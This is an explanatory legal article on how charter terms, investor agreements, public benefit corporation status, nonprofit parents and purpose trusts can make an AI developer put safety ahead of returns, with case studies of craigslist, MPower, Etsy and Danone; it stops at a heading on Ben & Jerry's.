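# Investor agreements and charter terms that put an AI developer's safety mission ahead of returns

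## What investors can normally demand, and which documents can change it

A mission clause is a term in a company's governing documents or investor agreements that ranks the company's stated purpose against its investors' profit. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted such clauses because they needed large amounts of outside money and worried about what investors might later demand. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders described shareholders as a danger to safe AI development. Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) recounts that by 2019 the company expected to need billions of dollars and set up a for-profit arm to raise them, with a cap on what investors could earn. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also sells stock to investors, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its directors.

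Both companies organised themselves under Delaware law, which determines what an investor can demand from a company that has written no special terms.

### What a stockholder buys

Stockholders in a Delaware corporation have a claim on its profits and vote for its directors, who must act in the stockholders' interest.

Stockholders normally cannot insist on a yearly share of the profits. Under the subchapter of the Delaware Code that opens with *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, directors "may" declare dividends, and they may also set the money aside for any proper purpose. Investors in a young technology company usually expect no dividends for years. They hope to sell their shares for more than they paid, so a decision that lowers the company's value hurts them even when no dividend was due.

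The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it set the default voting rules. Each share carries one vote, stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes take the seats. If the company fails to hold the election, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to order one. The stockholder must wait 30 days after the appointed date, or 13 months after the last meeting if the company never set a date. Between elections, the board runs the company and hires and fires its executives.

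The third thing, fiduciary duty, is directors' legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, who by default are the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, a State of Delaware guide to the state's corporate law, describes loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation, keeping one's own interests out of it, and considering which legal and ethical course will turn out best for the stockholders. Care means making informed decisions, and courts step in only when directors have been grossly negligent. A company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, creates the corporation and fixes its purpose, share classes and voting rights. It can also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

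Courts also apply the business judgment rule, a strong presumption in the directors' favour. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it proved unwise.

### eBay v. Newmark

The leading example of the limits of that leeway is Craigslist, a classified advertising website. It was a for-profit corporation, but its two controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. It had about 34 employees and carried nearly all advertisements free, charging only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. From 2002 a third stockholder, Phillip Knowlton, pressed for more revenue without success, and in 2004 he sold his 28.4% stake to the auction company eBay. eBay paid $32 million for the stake, of which Newmark and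 Buckmaster received $8 million each.

In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States. Its agreement with craigslist allowed this, at the price of some contractual rights to approve craigslist's decisions. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. On January 1, 2008, acting as directors, they took three measures:

- A rights plan, a device against takeovers, stopped eBay from buying more shares and in effect from selling its own in blocks larger than 14.99%.
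- A staggered board put directors up for election at different times. Craigslist's charter let a stockholder pile all its votes on one candidate, so with three seats open at once anyone holding more than a quarter of the shares could be sure of a seat. With one seat open at a time, the majority wins every time.
- An offer of one new share for every five went to any stockholder who gave craigslist first refusal over its shares. The two men accepted and eBay declined, which cut eBay's holding to 24.9%.

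eBay sued for breach of fiduciary duty. Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, rejected the defence on the facts and on the law. He found no proof that the culture produced value for stockholders, and he found that the two men had really acted to punish eBay for competing. On the law, he held that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation cannot use a rights plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". They had chosen the corporate form and had taken eBay's money. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", he wrote. He cancelled the rights plan and the share offer.

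The ruling is narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it to show that profit is the only lawful aim of a business. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for advertisements, and he wrote that courts will not question a rational judgment that charity, better pay or a particular culture benefits stockholders in the end. He added that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, there would have been no one to object. Although eBay won the argument about duty, Chandler let the staggered board stand, so eBay lost its power to put a director on the board.

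The rights plan failed legally because the two directors admitted that they did not want to maximise the company's value for its owners, and one of those owners objected. A board that wants to put safety first faces the same difficulty once it can no longer claim in good faith that caution increases the company's value.

### A delayed model and two different lawsuits

Suppose a developer finishes a model that would earn $2 billion in its first year, but its safety staff discover that the model sometimes gives usable help with attacks on power grids. The board delays the release for nine months while they fix the problem, and a competitor takes the customers. Can the investors sue over the delay? If the board had instead released the model despite knowing about the problem, could anyone sue over that decision?

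Investors in an ordinary corporation can sue over the delay, but they will probably lose. Directors have made a business judgment if they studied the problem and thought a dangerous release would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. They run a real risk only if they record that the delay will leave stockholders poorer in the long run as well as the short, and that they accept this. Even then, the investors would have to extend *eBay v. Newmark* beyond its facts, since that case concerned a defence against a stockholder and not the timing of a product.

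Almost nobody can sue over the mission because of the hasty release. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the people who depend on the power grid. A stockholder might have a claim if the release was illegal, because the duty of loyalty forbids directors to break the law for profit. People injured in an attack might seek damages afterwards, but only for their injuries. If the release is lawful and profitable, no one can sue on the ground that the company promised to be careful, even if the release is reckless.

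A term that helps directors defend themselves when investors sue protects the company from its investors, but only a term that lets somebody sue to enforce the mission binds the company to it. A clause can easily do the first without the second. For example, a clause that frees directors from any duty to seek the highest return allows them to be cautious, but it equally allows them to be reckless for reasons of their own.

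### Share classes and investor contracts

Stockholders who dislike a delay do better to vote the directors out at the next annual meeting than to sue, because the business judgment rule makes such suits hard to win. Newmark and Buckmaster could run craigslist as they liked because together they held 71.6% of the shares. But founders who have sold most of their company need some other way to keep control of the board.

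A share class is a set of shares with its own rights. Delaware law allows classes with full votes, limited votes or none, and section 102 of the Delaware Code requires the charter to set out the differences. A company can therefore sell investors shares that carry nearly all the profit and few of the votes, and reserve the shares that elect the board for a founder, a nonprofit or a trust. The rights of a class may also depend on outside events, including a decision by a named person or body. For instance, a charter could move votes from one class to another once a committee declares that a condition has been met.

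Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, a charter may go further and assign the board's powers to other people, who then take on the matching duties.

Unequal votes change who picks the directors, but not the duties directors owe once in office. Investors with few votes cannot replace the board that held the model back, though they can still sue it, with the same poor prospects as before. If the holders of the control shares choose directors who rush, the unequal votes give no one a new legal claim.

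Companies also sign contracts with their investors, as section 122(18) of the Delaware Code expressly allows. These contracts mostly favour the investor. For example, craigslist gave eBay a right to approve certain decisions. But an investor can also promise to give up rights, such as a say over when the company releases a product. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can agree to change it.

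### LLCs and public benefit corporations

A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of stockholders. Their contract, the operating agreement, sets many of the rules that statute sets for a corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement*, the members may expand, restrict or eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties, but they cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a minimum rule against cheating the other side out of what it bargained for.

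Language waiving fiduciary duties in an LLC agreement has to be exact. If the agreement does not address duties, courts apply the duties of loyalty and care from corporate law, as the law firm Weil explains in *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in LLC Operating Agreement*. Weil also describes a Delaware decision suggesting that stray wording elsewhere in an agreement can restore duties that the members had clearly waived. Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* draws on a 2021 case for the standard that the intention to eliminate duties must be "plain and unambiguous".

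A well-drafted operating agreement gives a company about as much protection as it can get in the case of the delayed model. Investors who have waived the managers' duty to seek profit for them have very little left to sue over. OpenAI used an agreement of this kind for its capped-profit company. The members may also expand the managers' duties, so they could require the managers to put safety first. But the members would be best placed to enforce that requirement, and investors seldom want to sue a company for putting profit ahead of safety, so it has force mainly when at least one member invested to support the mission.

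Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is still a corporation, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. A board that delays a model can therefore say openly that it gave weight to something other than returns, which Newmark and Buckmaster could not safely do. Those who would benefit from caution gain much less, because directors owe them no duty on account of the stated benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance.

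Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is easy to confuse with B Corp certification, a private label that the nonprofit B Lab grants to companies that meet its standards. PBC status comes from a company's charter and changes its directors' legal duties. Outside certification is optional for a PBC under the Delaware Code, and a company that drops the B Corp label keeps whatever duties its charter imposes.

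### Nonprofit parents and purpose trusts

Nobody owns stock in a charitable nonprofit, so nobody can demand a return from it. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate, which Latsonas quotes, declared the organisation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose and barred private persons from its income. A nonprofit can still control a company that takes outside investment. The nonprofit's directors then choose who runs the company, and they must serve the charitable purpose when they choose. The outside investors keep whatever rights they have in the company.

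Here the state attorney general can sue if the developer does not wait. Donors and the public generally cannot, because they lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), a podcast interview, the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui explained that Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it formed its entities there, and California's did because almost all of its charitable assets were there. She thought an attorney general could remove directors who betrayed the charitable purpose and appoint new ones.

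She was less sure what consequences an individual director would face. When her host pointed out that insurance would probably cover any penalty, she conceded that the duty had no real force, though she doubted that a policy would cover total negligence. She also noted that California had a political reason not to act, since a company then worth $300 billion might move elsewhere. A charitable purpose is therefore binding as long as a public official chooses to spend effort and political capital on enforcing it.

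A purpose trust is enforced by a private person rather than the attorney general. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a stated aim and needs no beneficiaries. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes such a trust valid even if its aim is not charitable, provided the aim is possible to achieve. The trust document can name someone to enforce it, and the statute provides for a court to appoint someone if no named person remains willing and able to serve. If the trust holds the shares that elect a company's board, the trustees can vote them for the stated aim with no personal profit at stake.

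Delaware's legislators revised these rules in the Trust Act 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust. The enforcer of a trust without beneficiaries may now help settle disputes about the trust and modify it out of court, according to a synopsis of the bill on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. The enforcer, who can sue over the trust's purpose, may therefore also help rewrite its terms. The enforcer's claim is against the trustees, not the company. After a hasty release, the enforcer would have to argue that the trustees had failed the trust's purpose, for instance by keeping in office the directors who approved the release.

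## Clauses that permit, clauses that require, and who can sue

Mission clauses differ in how much choice they leave to the people who run the company. The developer whose new model could help with attacks on power grids might have any of these in its documents, from the weakest to the strongest:

- A notice warns investors that the company may put safety ahead of their returns.
- A permissive clause lets directors give up profit for the mission but does not make them do so.
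- A balancing duty makes directors weigh the mission against returns and leaves the result to them.
- A mission-first duty makes directors prefer the mission whenever it conflicts with returns.
- An exclusive clause forbids directors to weigh anything but the mission on stated matters, such as whether a model is safe to release.

Balancing duties, mission-first duties and exclusive clauses are all mandatory, because directors who ignore the mission breach them. The wording of a clause seldom settles whether anyone can act on a breach.

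### Notice and permission

The Delaware Code requires a PBC to state its status on its stock certificates and in the notice of every stockholders' meeting. If its name does not show that it is a PBC, it must also tell anyone who buys new shares from it, except in a registered public offering. But notice alone does not change directors' duties. When eBay bought its stake in craigslist, the site was already giving away nearly all its advertisements, and eBay still won its claim against the rights plan.

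An ordinary Delaware corporation cannot easily permit its directors to put a safety mission ahead of returns. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes that many states have statutes letting directors consider employees, customers and the community. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation, however, may consider them only as far as this helps stockholders. Founders might try to change that in the charter, since section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows provisions that define and limit the directors' powers, provided they are not contrary to Delaware law. But a charter cannot even spare directors from damages for disloyalty, so founders probably cannot use one to remove the duty of loyalty to stockholders from an ordinary corporation.

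The members of an LLC can eliminate their managers' fiduciary duties, which gives the managers the broadest permission available to put safety ahead of returns. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* states a policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. Managers also have a defence if they relied in good faith on the agreement's terms, unless the agreement says otherwise. A manager who delayed a power-grid model because he honestly thought the agreement allowed it would therefore be fairly safe from liability, even if he had misread it.

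The implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing still applies, but it offers little help to an investor who merely dislikes the delay, since the investor agreed to the term that permits it. The covenant might help if the managers cited safety as a pretext for holding the model back while quietly licensing it to another company they owned.

The LLC Act treats duties and liability separately, so an operating agreement can oblige managers to put the mission first and also eliminate all liability for failing to do so, except for a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant. Whether a mission-first clause has force therefore depends on the liability clause as well.

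### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) of the corporation law requires a PBC's board to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people affected and the stated benefit. The clause is mandatory because its verb is "shall", but the law does not weight or rank the three interests. Section 365(b) protects almost any balance that directors strike. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

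If the developer is a PBC, its directors meet their duty when they read the safety staff's report on the power-grid model, estimate the lost sales, and vote for the nine-month delay. They very probably also meet it if they consider the same report and estimates but vote to release the model at once, reasoning that earlier revenue will pay for later safety research. A sensible person could approve either decision, and section 365 requires no more than that.

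A director who owns the company's stock can also count as "disinterested". Under section 365(c), stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director balances stockholders' returns against other interests, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. Even a director with a billion dollars in shares can therefore qualify as disinterested when weighing the share price against public safety.

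Directors who fail to balance will rarely owe damages. Unless they had a conflict of interest, section 365(c) keeps the failure from counting as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of the rule on damages. A company whose charter has the usual term protecting directors from damages for carelessness therefore also protects them from damages for neglecting the mission. A court could still order the board to stop or to decide again, but such an order would achieve little once customers have the model.

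The protection in section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A charter can therefore make a failure to balance count as disloyalty and expose directors to damages for it. Founders could make more use of this one exception.

People who would be harmed by a hasty release have no claim under these provisions, because under section 365(b) the directors owe them no duty. The board weighs three interests, including that of people who depend on the power grid, but those people cannot sue over how it weighs them.

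### Drakes Landing

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no Delaware court wrote an opinion on what a PBC's directors owe in a sale of control until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues describe the decision as the first direct case law of any kind on PBCs in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

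MPower Financing is a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education. According to Cooley, an attempt to sell new shares failed in late 2024, and MPower's loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. Two lenders, which already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock, offered more money if they could convert their existing debt into shares at $2.25 each. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake to about 85%, and they also gained the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board. A committee of three independent directors looked for alternatives and approved the deal.

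Other stockholders sued the committee, arguing mainly that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer. In an ordinary corporation they would have relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case under which directors who sell control must try to get stockholders the best value reasonably available. Cook held that *Revlon* cannot govern directors who must by law balance other interests against the price. Because he could dismiss the case under section 365(b), he did not decide whether courts should still review such a sale more strictly than a routine business decision.

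The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were independent, so they had to show that the committee was uninformed or that its decision was so bad as to amount to waste. For a PBC board, being informed means being informed about all three interests. The plaintiffs had complained only about the price of their shares and had said nothing about the students, which in effect was partly why they lost.

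The ruling gives PBC directors real protection from investors. But Cooley cautions that MPower won because of what the plaintiffs left out of their complaint, not because its records showed that the committee had weighed the mission.

It is much less clear how *Drakes Landing* affects someone who wants to enforce a mission. Cooley reads it as requiring a plaintiff to allege that the board did not inform itself about any of the three interests. Taken literally, that reading would defeat many mission suits too. A stockholder could prove that the directors never opened the safety report and still lose because they had studied the finances carefully. That would be a strange result, since a board that never looked at one of the interests can hardly have balanced it against the others, but Cook did not have to decide the point.

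In May 2025, a group of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's plan to become a PBC. Their letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice", because only large stockholders can enforce it and no reported case showed that any ever had. *Drakes Landing* doesn't weaken this point, because the plaintiffs sued to get better terms for themselves rather than to enforce a mission.

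### Who can bring a suit under section 367

Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits suits over the balancing duty to plaintiffs who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

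Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how far apart the two tests can be. At the offer price of $83 a share, the holding needed to sue was

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}100 \text{ shares.}$$

The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price. Had it stayed private at the same value, plaintiffs would have needed 2% of its stock, or about 265 million shares worth about $22 billion. Listing therefore cut the required stake by a factor of 11,000. The number of shares required depends on the market price, since the law values them on the date of the suit. If the price doubled, about 12,050 shares would be enough.

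Thus only a private company's biggest investors can enforce its mission, if anyone can, and they have the least reason to want it to earn less. After the company goes public, a charitable foundation could buy enough shares to sue, or worried employees could pool theirs. The law does not require any of them to hold voting shares.

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors probably could not sue the board themselves. They elect directors through a special class of shares, and Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that these shares are few and carry only a very small financial claim. On those facts, the trustees' holding would fall well short of the 2% threshold for suing, and most likely short of the $2 million threshold too. They can replace a board that neglects the mission, but they would need an ordinary stockholder to take it to court.

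The low threshold for listed companies also helps investors who think the board cares too much about the mission. The balancing duty covers stockholders' returns as well as the public benefit, so a hedge fund that objects to the delayed model needs the same $2 million stake as a foundation that objects to a hasty release. The hedge fund may also have more reason to pay for a lawsuit, because it would profit if the share price rose.

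Plaintiffs must meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. They must have held stock when the board made the decision, so nobody can buy stock after a reckless release in order to challenge it. They also seem unable to avoid the ownership threshold by suing in another form. Section 367 of the Delaware Code was headed "Derivative suits" in 2017, but its present text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

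Stockholders with fewer shares can still ask for documents. Cook twice pointed out that the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* had not used their right to inspect the company's records before suing, and Cooley expects future plaintiffs to inspect records first. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. But the board chooses the objectives and standards for that report, and it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require it to.

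### Leaving PBC status

A company can also drop the balancing duty by ceasing to be a PBC. Until 2020, a Delaware corporation needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Amendments signed on July 16, 2020 removed that requirement, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. A simple majority is now enough, which Morrison Foerster notes is the standard for ordinary charter amendments.

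The amendments also ended the special appraisal rights that came with conversion. Appraisal lets a stockholder who opposes a change demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. Without these rights, a company no longer risks a large cash bill from objecting investors when it adopts or abandons PBC status. Delaware made conversion easier to encourage more companies to become PBCs, but the amendments made it just as easy to give up that status.

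Even a majority-vote rule makes conversion somewhat harder, because directors have to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. Investors therefore cannot force a conversion on a board they do not control. Founders who want more protection can use section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code, which allows a charter to require a larger vote than the law does, for the stock as a whole or for a particular class. They can restore the old two-thirds rule for their own company, or give a nonprofit or a trust a veto. Without such a term, the board and the holders of most of the votes can together end PBC status.

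### Putting the mission first

OpenAI wrote into the operating agreement of its capped-profit LLC that the company's duty to its mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The LLC Act plainly allows such a term.

A PBC is a harder case. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require the same priority in the charter of OpenAI's new PBC, citing section 102(b)(1) as authority. But section 102(b)(1) does not allow charter terms contrary to Delaware law, and section 365(a) requires directors to balance competing interests. A director who must always prefer the mission is arguably not balancing anything. However, section 365 does not require equal weights, and directors who always favored the mission for sensible reasons would be within their rights. A charter that requires them in advance to do so could count as one way to strike the balance. No Delaware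 court has decided the question.

Exclusive clauses raise the same doubt more strongly, because they exclude the stockholders' interest from the decisions they cover. OpenAI has had such a clause for safety and security matters since October 2025. Section 365(b) may not protect decisions made under an exclusive clause, because it covers decisions that involve balancing and these do not. Directors would presumably fall back on the business judgment rule, which protects them well enough.

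Founders can also use section 141(a) of the Delaware Code to move decisions from the board to another body, such as a safety panel that decides when to release a model. Section 141(d) allows a milder change, which leaves the decision with the board but gives some directors more votes than others. Either arrangement could give people chosen for their commitment to the mission control over a release, whatever the charter tells directors to consider.

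### What the purpose clauses commit companies to

Every mandatory clause depends on the purpose it refers to. MPower's mission of getting international students access to finance is fairly easy to check by counting the students and the loans, but AI developers' purposes are far vaguer.

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced this phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found the change in copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. OpenAI's operating agreement referred to a mission of ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed and benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that is as capable as people in all areas.

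Both companies' clauses make building advanced AI part of the purpose. A board that rushed out the power-grid model could argue that it was serving the mission as well as the stockholders. A plaintiff would have to rely on the word "responsibly" in Anthropic's clause or "safe" in OpenAI's, and neither clause defines its word. Anthropic's rewording replaced three kinds of improvement with a single phrase about the long term. That arguably makes a costly delay easier to defend, but it gives a court even less to measure.

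Cooley advises companies to define their public benefit precisely, because directors can only balance interests that they have identified. But a clause that an AI developer wrote in 2021 to forbid particular dangers could easily have missed the ones that mattered by 2026. A clause that names specific procedures, such as an outside safety test before each release, would be easier to enforce, but the developer could also more easily comply with it while ignoring a danger that the test does not cover.

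### Does mandatory wording work without an outside enforcer?

Not For Private Gain, a letter whose signatories include Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations (PBCs), argued that a mission-first duty in OpenAI's charter would not be enough on its own. The letter asked for that duty along with either broad powers for the nonprofit over the PBC's board or some other independent enforcement regime. It pointed out that the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's directors and not the PBC's. If the nonprofit cannot make the PBC follow the mission, the attorneys general cannot use their authority over the nonprofit to enforce it.

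They also argued that the power to fire directors cannot make up for weak wording. A PBC director elected by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance as one elected by investors. If that duty leads a director to favour profit in some situation, the nonprofit can dismiss the director, but the replacement will have the same duty in the same situation.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the balancing duty is unenforceable. If directors have so much freedom that nobody can make them pursue the mission, investors will also struggle to make them pursue profit, and a nonprofit can lawfully appoint directors who nearly always choose the mission. *Drakes Landing*, decided a year after the letter, supports that reply. In that case, who picks the directors matters more than whether they must balance or must put the mission first. The letter's argument is stronger for directors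 who do not share the nonprofit's priorities, because a balancing duty, unlike a mission-first duty, gives them a lawful reason to choose profit. OpenAI's lawyers accepted in May 2025 that its PBC directors would have to balance stockholders' interests, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who obtained their letter to California's attorney general.

Mandatory wording may still influence directors whom nobody sues. The legal scholar Edward Rock argued in *Saints and Sinners* (1997) that Delaware judges shape directors' conduct largely through the praise and blame in their opinions, though they seldom hold anyone liable. On this view, a duty can affect conscientious directors by showing them what people expect of them. But Rock was writing about ordinary corporations, on which Delaware judges had written many opinions. For guidance, PBC directors have *Drakes Landing*,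 in which Cook had no occasion to describe a failure to serve a mission.

The advice lawyers now give is a more practical argument for mandatory wording. Cooley tells PBC boards to record, as they decide, how they weighed all three interests, because boards whose files cover only the finances could lose the protection of section 365(b). A board that follows this advice has to ask its safety staff for a report and record the discussion in its minutes. A permissive clause would create no such pressure. But boards feel this pressure because they fear a stockholder's suit, so even this benefit depends on somebody being able to sue.

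Lawyers close to AI developers tend to describe the balancing duty as a freedom. Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside counsel, write that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue stockholders' interests along with the mission. Simmerman, one of those lawyers, and colleagues conclude from *Drakes Landing* that PBC boards have "significant protection and flexibility". That description is fair in practice, because although the duty is mandatory on paper, directors have so far mainly used it as a permissive clause with better legal protection.

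### The Windfall Clause

A company can also make a promise about money, which is easier to measure than safety. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers commit in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity. The proposal measures profits against the output of the world economy, and a company would owe nothing unless its profits reached a level that no company could achieve without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI.

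The legal objection is that directors may not give away stockholders' money for its own sake, the argument that defeated Newmark and Buckmaster. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that Delaware law lets corporations make charitable gifts, and that courts give directors wide discretion to decide when generosity serves the business. A developer that signs the clause could gain goodwill, attract employees and reduce the risk of hostile regulation. These benefits would come now, while the payment is distant and unlikely, so the promise costs stockholders little when directors make it.

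The argument is persuasive when a company makes the promise long before it is close to such profits. It weakens as the profits become more likely, because the expected cost rises and a court might find it harder to accept that goodwill is worth the price. Courts have approved corporate gifts, but those gifts were tiny compared with the sums at issue here. PBC status would help, because directors could defend the promise as part of the company's public benefit without having to show that it pays for itself.

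The Windfall Clause governs what happens to a company's profits, not how the company earns them, so it would not delay the release of the power-grid model. It is easier to enforce than most mission clauses. If the company makes the promise in a contract with a charity or a trust, the recipient can sue for the money, and a court can calculate what the company owes. OpenAI pursued a similar aim with its capped profit, which limited investors' returns through their own contracts.

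## Companies that dropped benefit status or certification, and companies that kept it

Etsy, Danone and Ben & Jerry's made promises about their missions before most AI developers existed, and investors or parent companies have since opposed several of those promises. The promises had very different legal force. Etsy had a private certification, Danone had a status under French law, and Ben & Jerry's had a contract with its owner.

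### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, obtained B Corp certification in 2012. Fortune (2015) noted that the label had no real legal significance. The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy*, a commentary on the company's 2015 stock-market listing, pointed out that Etsy was still an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors had the traditional duties. The rule in *eBay v. Newmark* therefore applied to Etsy's board as much as to craigslist's. Directors who spent money on the environment had to be able to say that it helped the business.

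B Lab required certified companies to become benefit corporations within four years of their state passing a benefit-corporation law, or lose their certification. The deadline for Delaware companies was 2017. When Etsy was preparing to list, *Etsy's IPO* (Hanson Bridgett, 2015) noted that the company could convert beforehand or wait, in which case its new stockholders would control the decision. Etsy went public without converting.

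On May 2, 2017, the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy, publicly urged the company to explore a sale. The fund complained of slowing sales growth and rising costs, according to Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017). It valued the shares, then trading at $11.32, at $15.50 in an immediate sale and at up to $30 if Etsy improved its operations. Technical.ly (2017) reports that the fund's Seth Wunder objected in particular to operating expenses of nearly a quarter of revenue. The board replaced the chief executive in early May, and layoffs followed. *Activism* (2017), on the DealLawyers.com Blog, attributed the change to investor pressure and concluded that certification had not protected Etsy.

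Etsy then let its B Corp certification lapse, but the dates do not suggest that the hedge fund caused this. On April 6, almost four weeks before the fund made its campaign public, Gunther (2017), in *B Corporations, at a crossroads*, already thought that the board would probably decline to propose a conversion. In its own announcement, reproduced in EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, Etsy wrote that it had been saying so publicly for the past year. The reason it gave was that conversion was "complicated, and untested" for a company already listed. That was a fair description in 2017, when Delaware still required approval from holders of two-thirds of the shares and no listed company had yet converted. Investors may have pressed Etsy on the matter privately, but the pressure on record concerned growth, costs and a sale.

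Etsy never had a legal duty to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, and it gave up its B Corp certification to avoid taking on that duty by converting to a public benefit corporation (PBC). Converting might not have helped Etsy much against Black-and-White. The fund would have kept its votes, and a 2% stake is enough to sue a PBC's board for giving too little weight to stockholders' returns.

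### Danone

On June 26, 2020, the French dairy and water group Danone became the first listed company to adopt the legal status of *entreprise à mission*, or company with a mission, under France's Pacte law. The New York Times, as quoted by Econlib, described the status as allowing a company to take greater account of social and environmental issues, which would mean it permits this but doesn't require it. About 99% of shareholders approved the change, though the investment firm Artisan Partners did not. Emmanuel Faber, Danone's chairman and chief executive, told shareholders that they had toppled the statue of Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that a business's responsibility is to make profits.

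Less than nine months later the board removed him from both posts. The pressure on Faber is well documented:

- Causeway Capital Management had been in private talks with management since the middle of 2020, when the pandemic hurt sales of bottled water and senior executives were leaving, according to Institutional Investor's *Inside Artisan's Battle With Danone*.
- Bluebell Capital Partners, a London activist fund, took a stake and asked Danone to separate the two posts and replace Faber as chief executive.
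- Artisan, which Just Food identifies as the third-largest shareholder with 3%, joined in. It published a letter on February 11, 2021, calling for a split of the two roles and an independent chairman.
- When Danone announced that Faber would step down as chief executive, Bluebell reportedly demanded within days that he go as chairman too.

Artisan and Bluebell together owned less than 6% of the company, according to The Conversation. Cantale (2021) calls this kind of activism a low-cost version of acquisition because the investors get the changes they want for a fraction of the price.

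The activists complained mainly about Danone's poor operating record and questionable use of capital, as investors might at any company. Econlib suggests that the press may have unfairly cast Faber's critics as enemies of responsible capitalism because he was so well known for it. But Bluebell also said that Danone under Faber had not found the right balance between shareholder value and sustainability, so the mission was part of the dispute. Activists may also be drawn to such companies. The title of DesJardine, Durand and Marti (2020), which the University of Montpellier cites, says that hedge funds target socially responsible firms.

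The demands were about who ran Danone and how, and the company kept its mission status after Faber left. Gilles Schnepp, the independent director to whom Artisan had addressed its letter, praised the company's commitment to sustainability. FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021) called such statements lip service and doubted that sustainability would remain a strategic priority. The researchers Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin wrote in Le Monde that week that it was too early to say whether the status had failed, because a company can pursue its stated aims under another chief executive.

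They were right about the law, but the status had not protected Faber himself. Investors who dislike how managers use a permissive clause can leave the clause in place and push to replace the managers, and they don't need to win a vote if the board gives way first. Shareholders gave up very little in the June 2020 vote because they could still press for a different chief executive, so the 99% approval was a weaker mandate than it looked.

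### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

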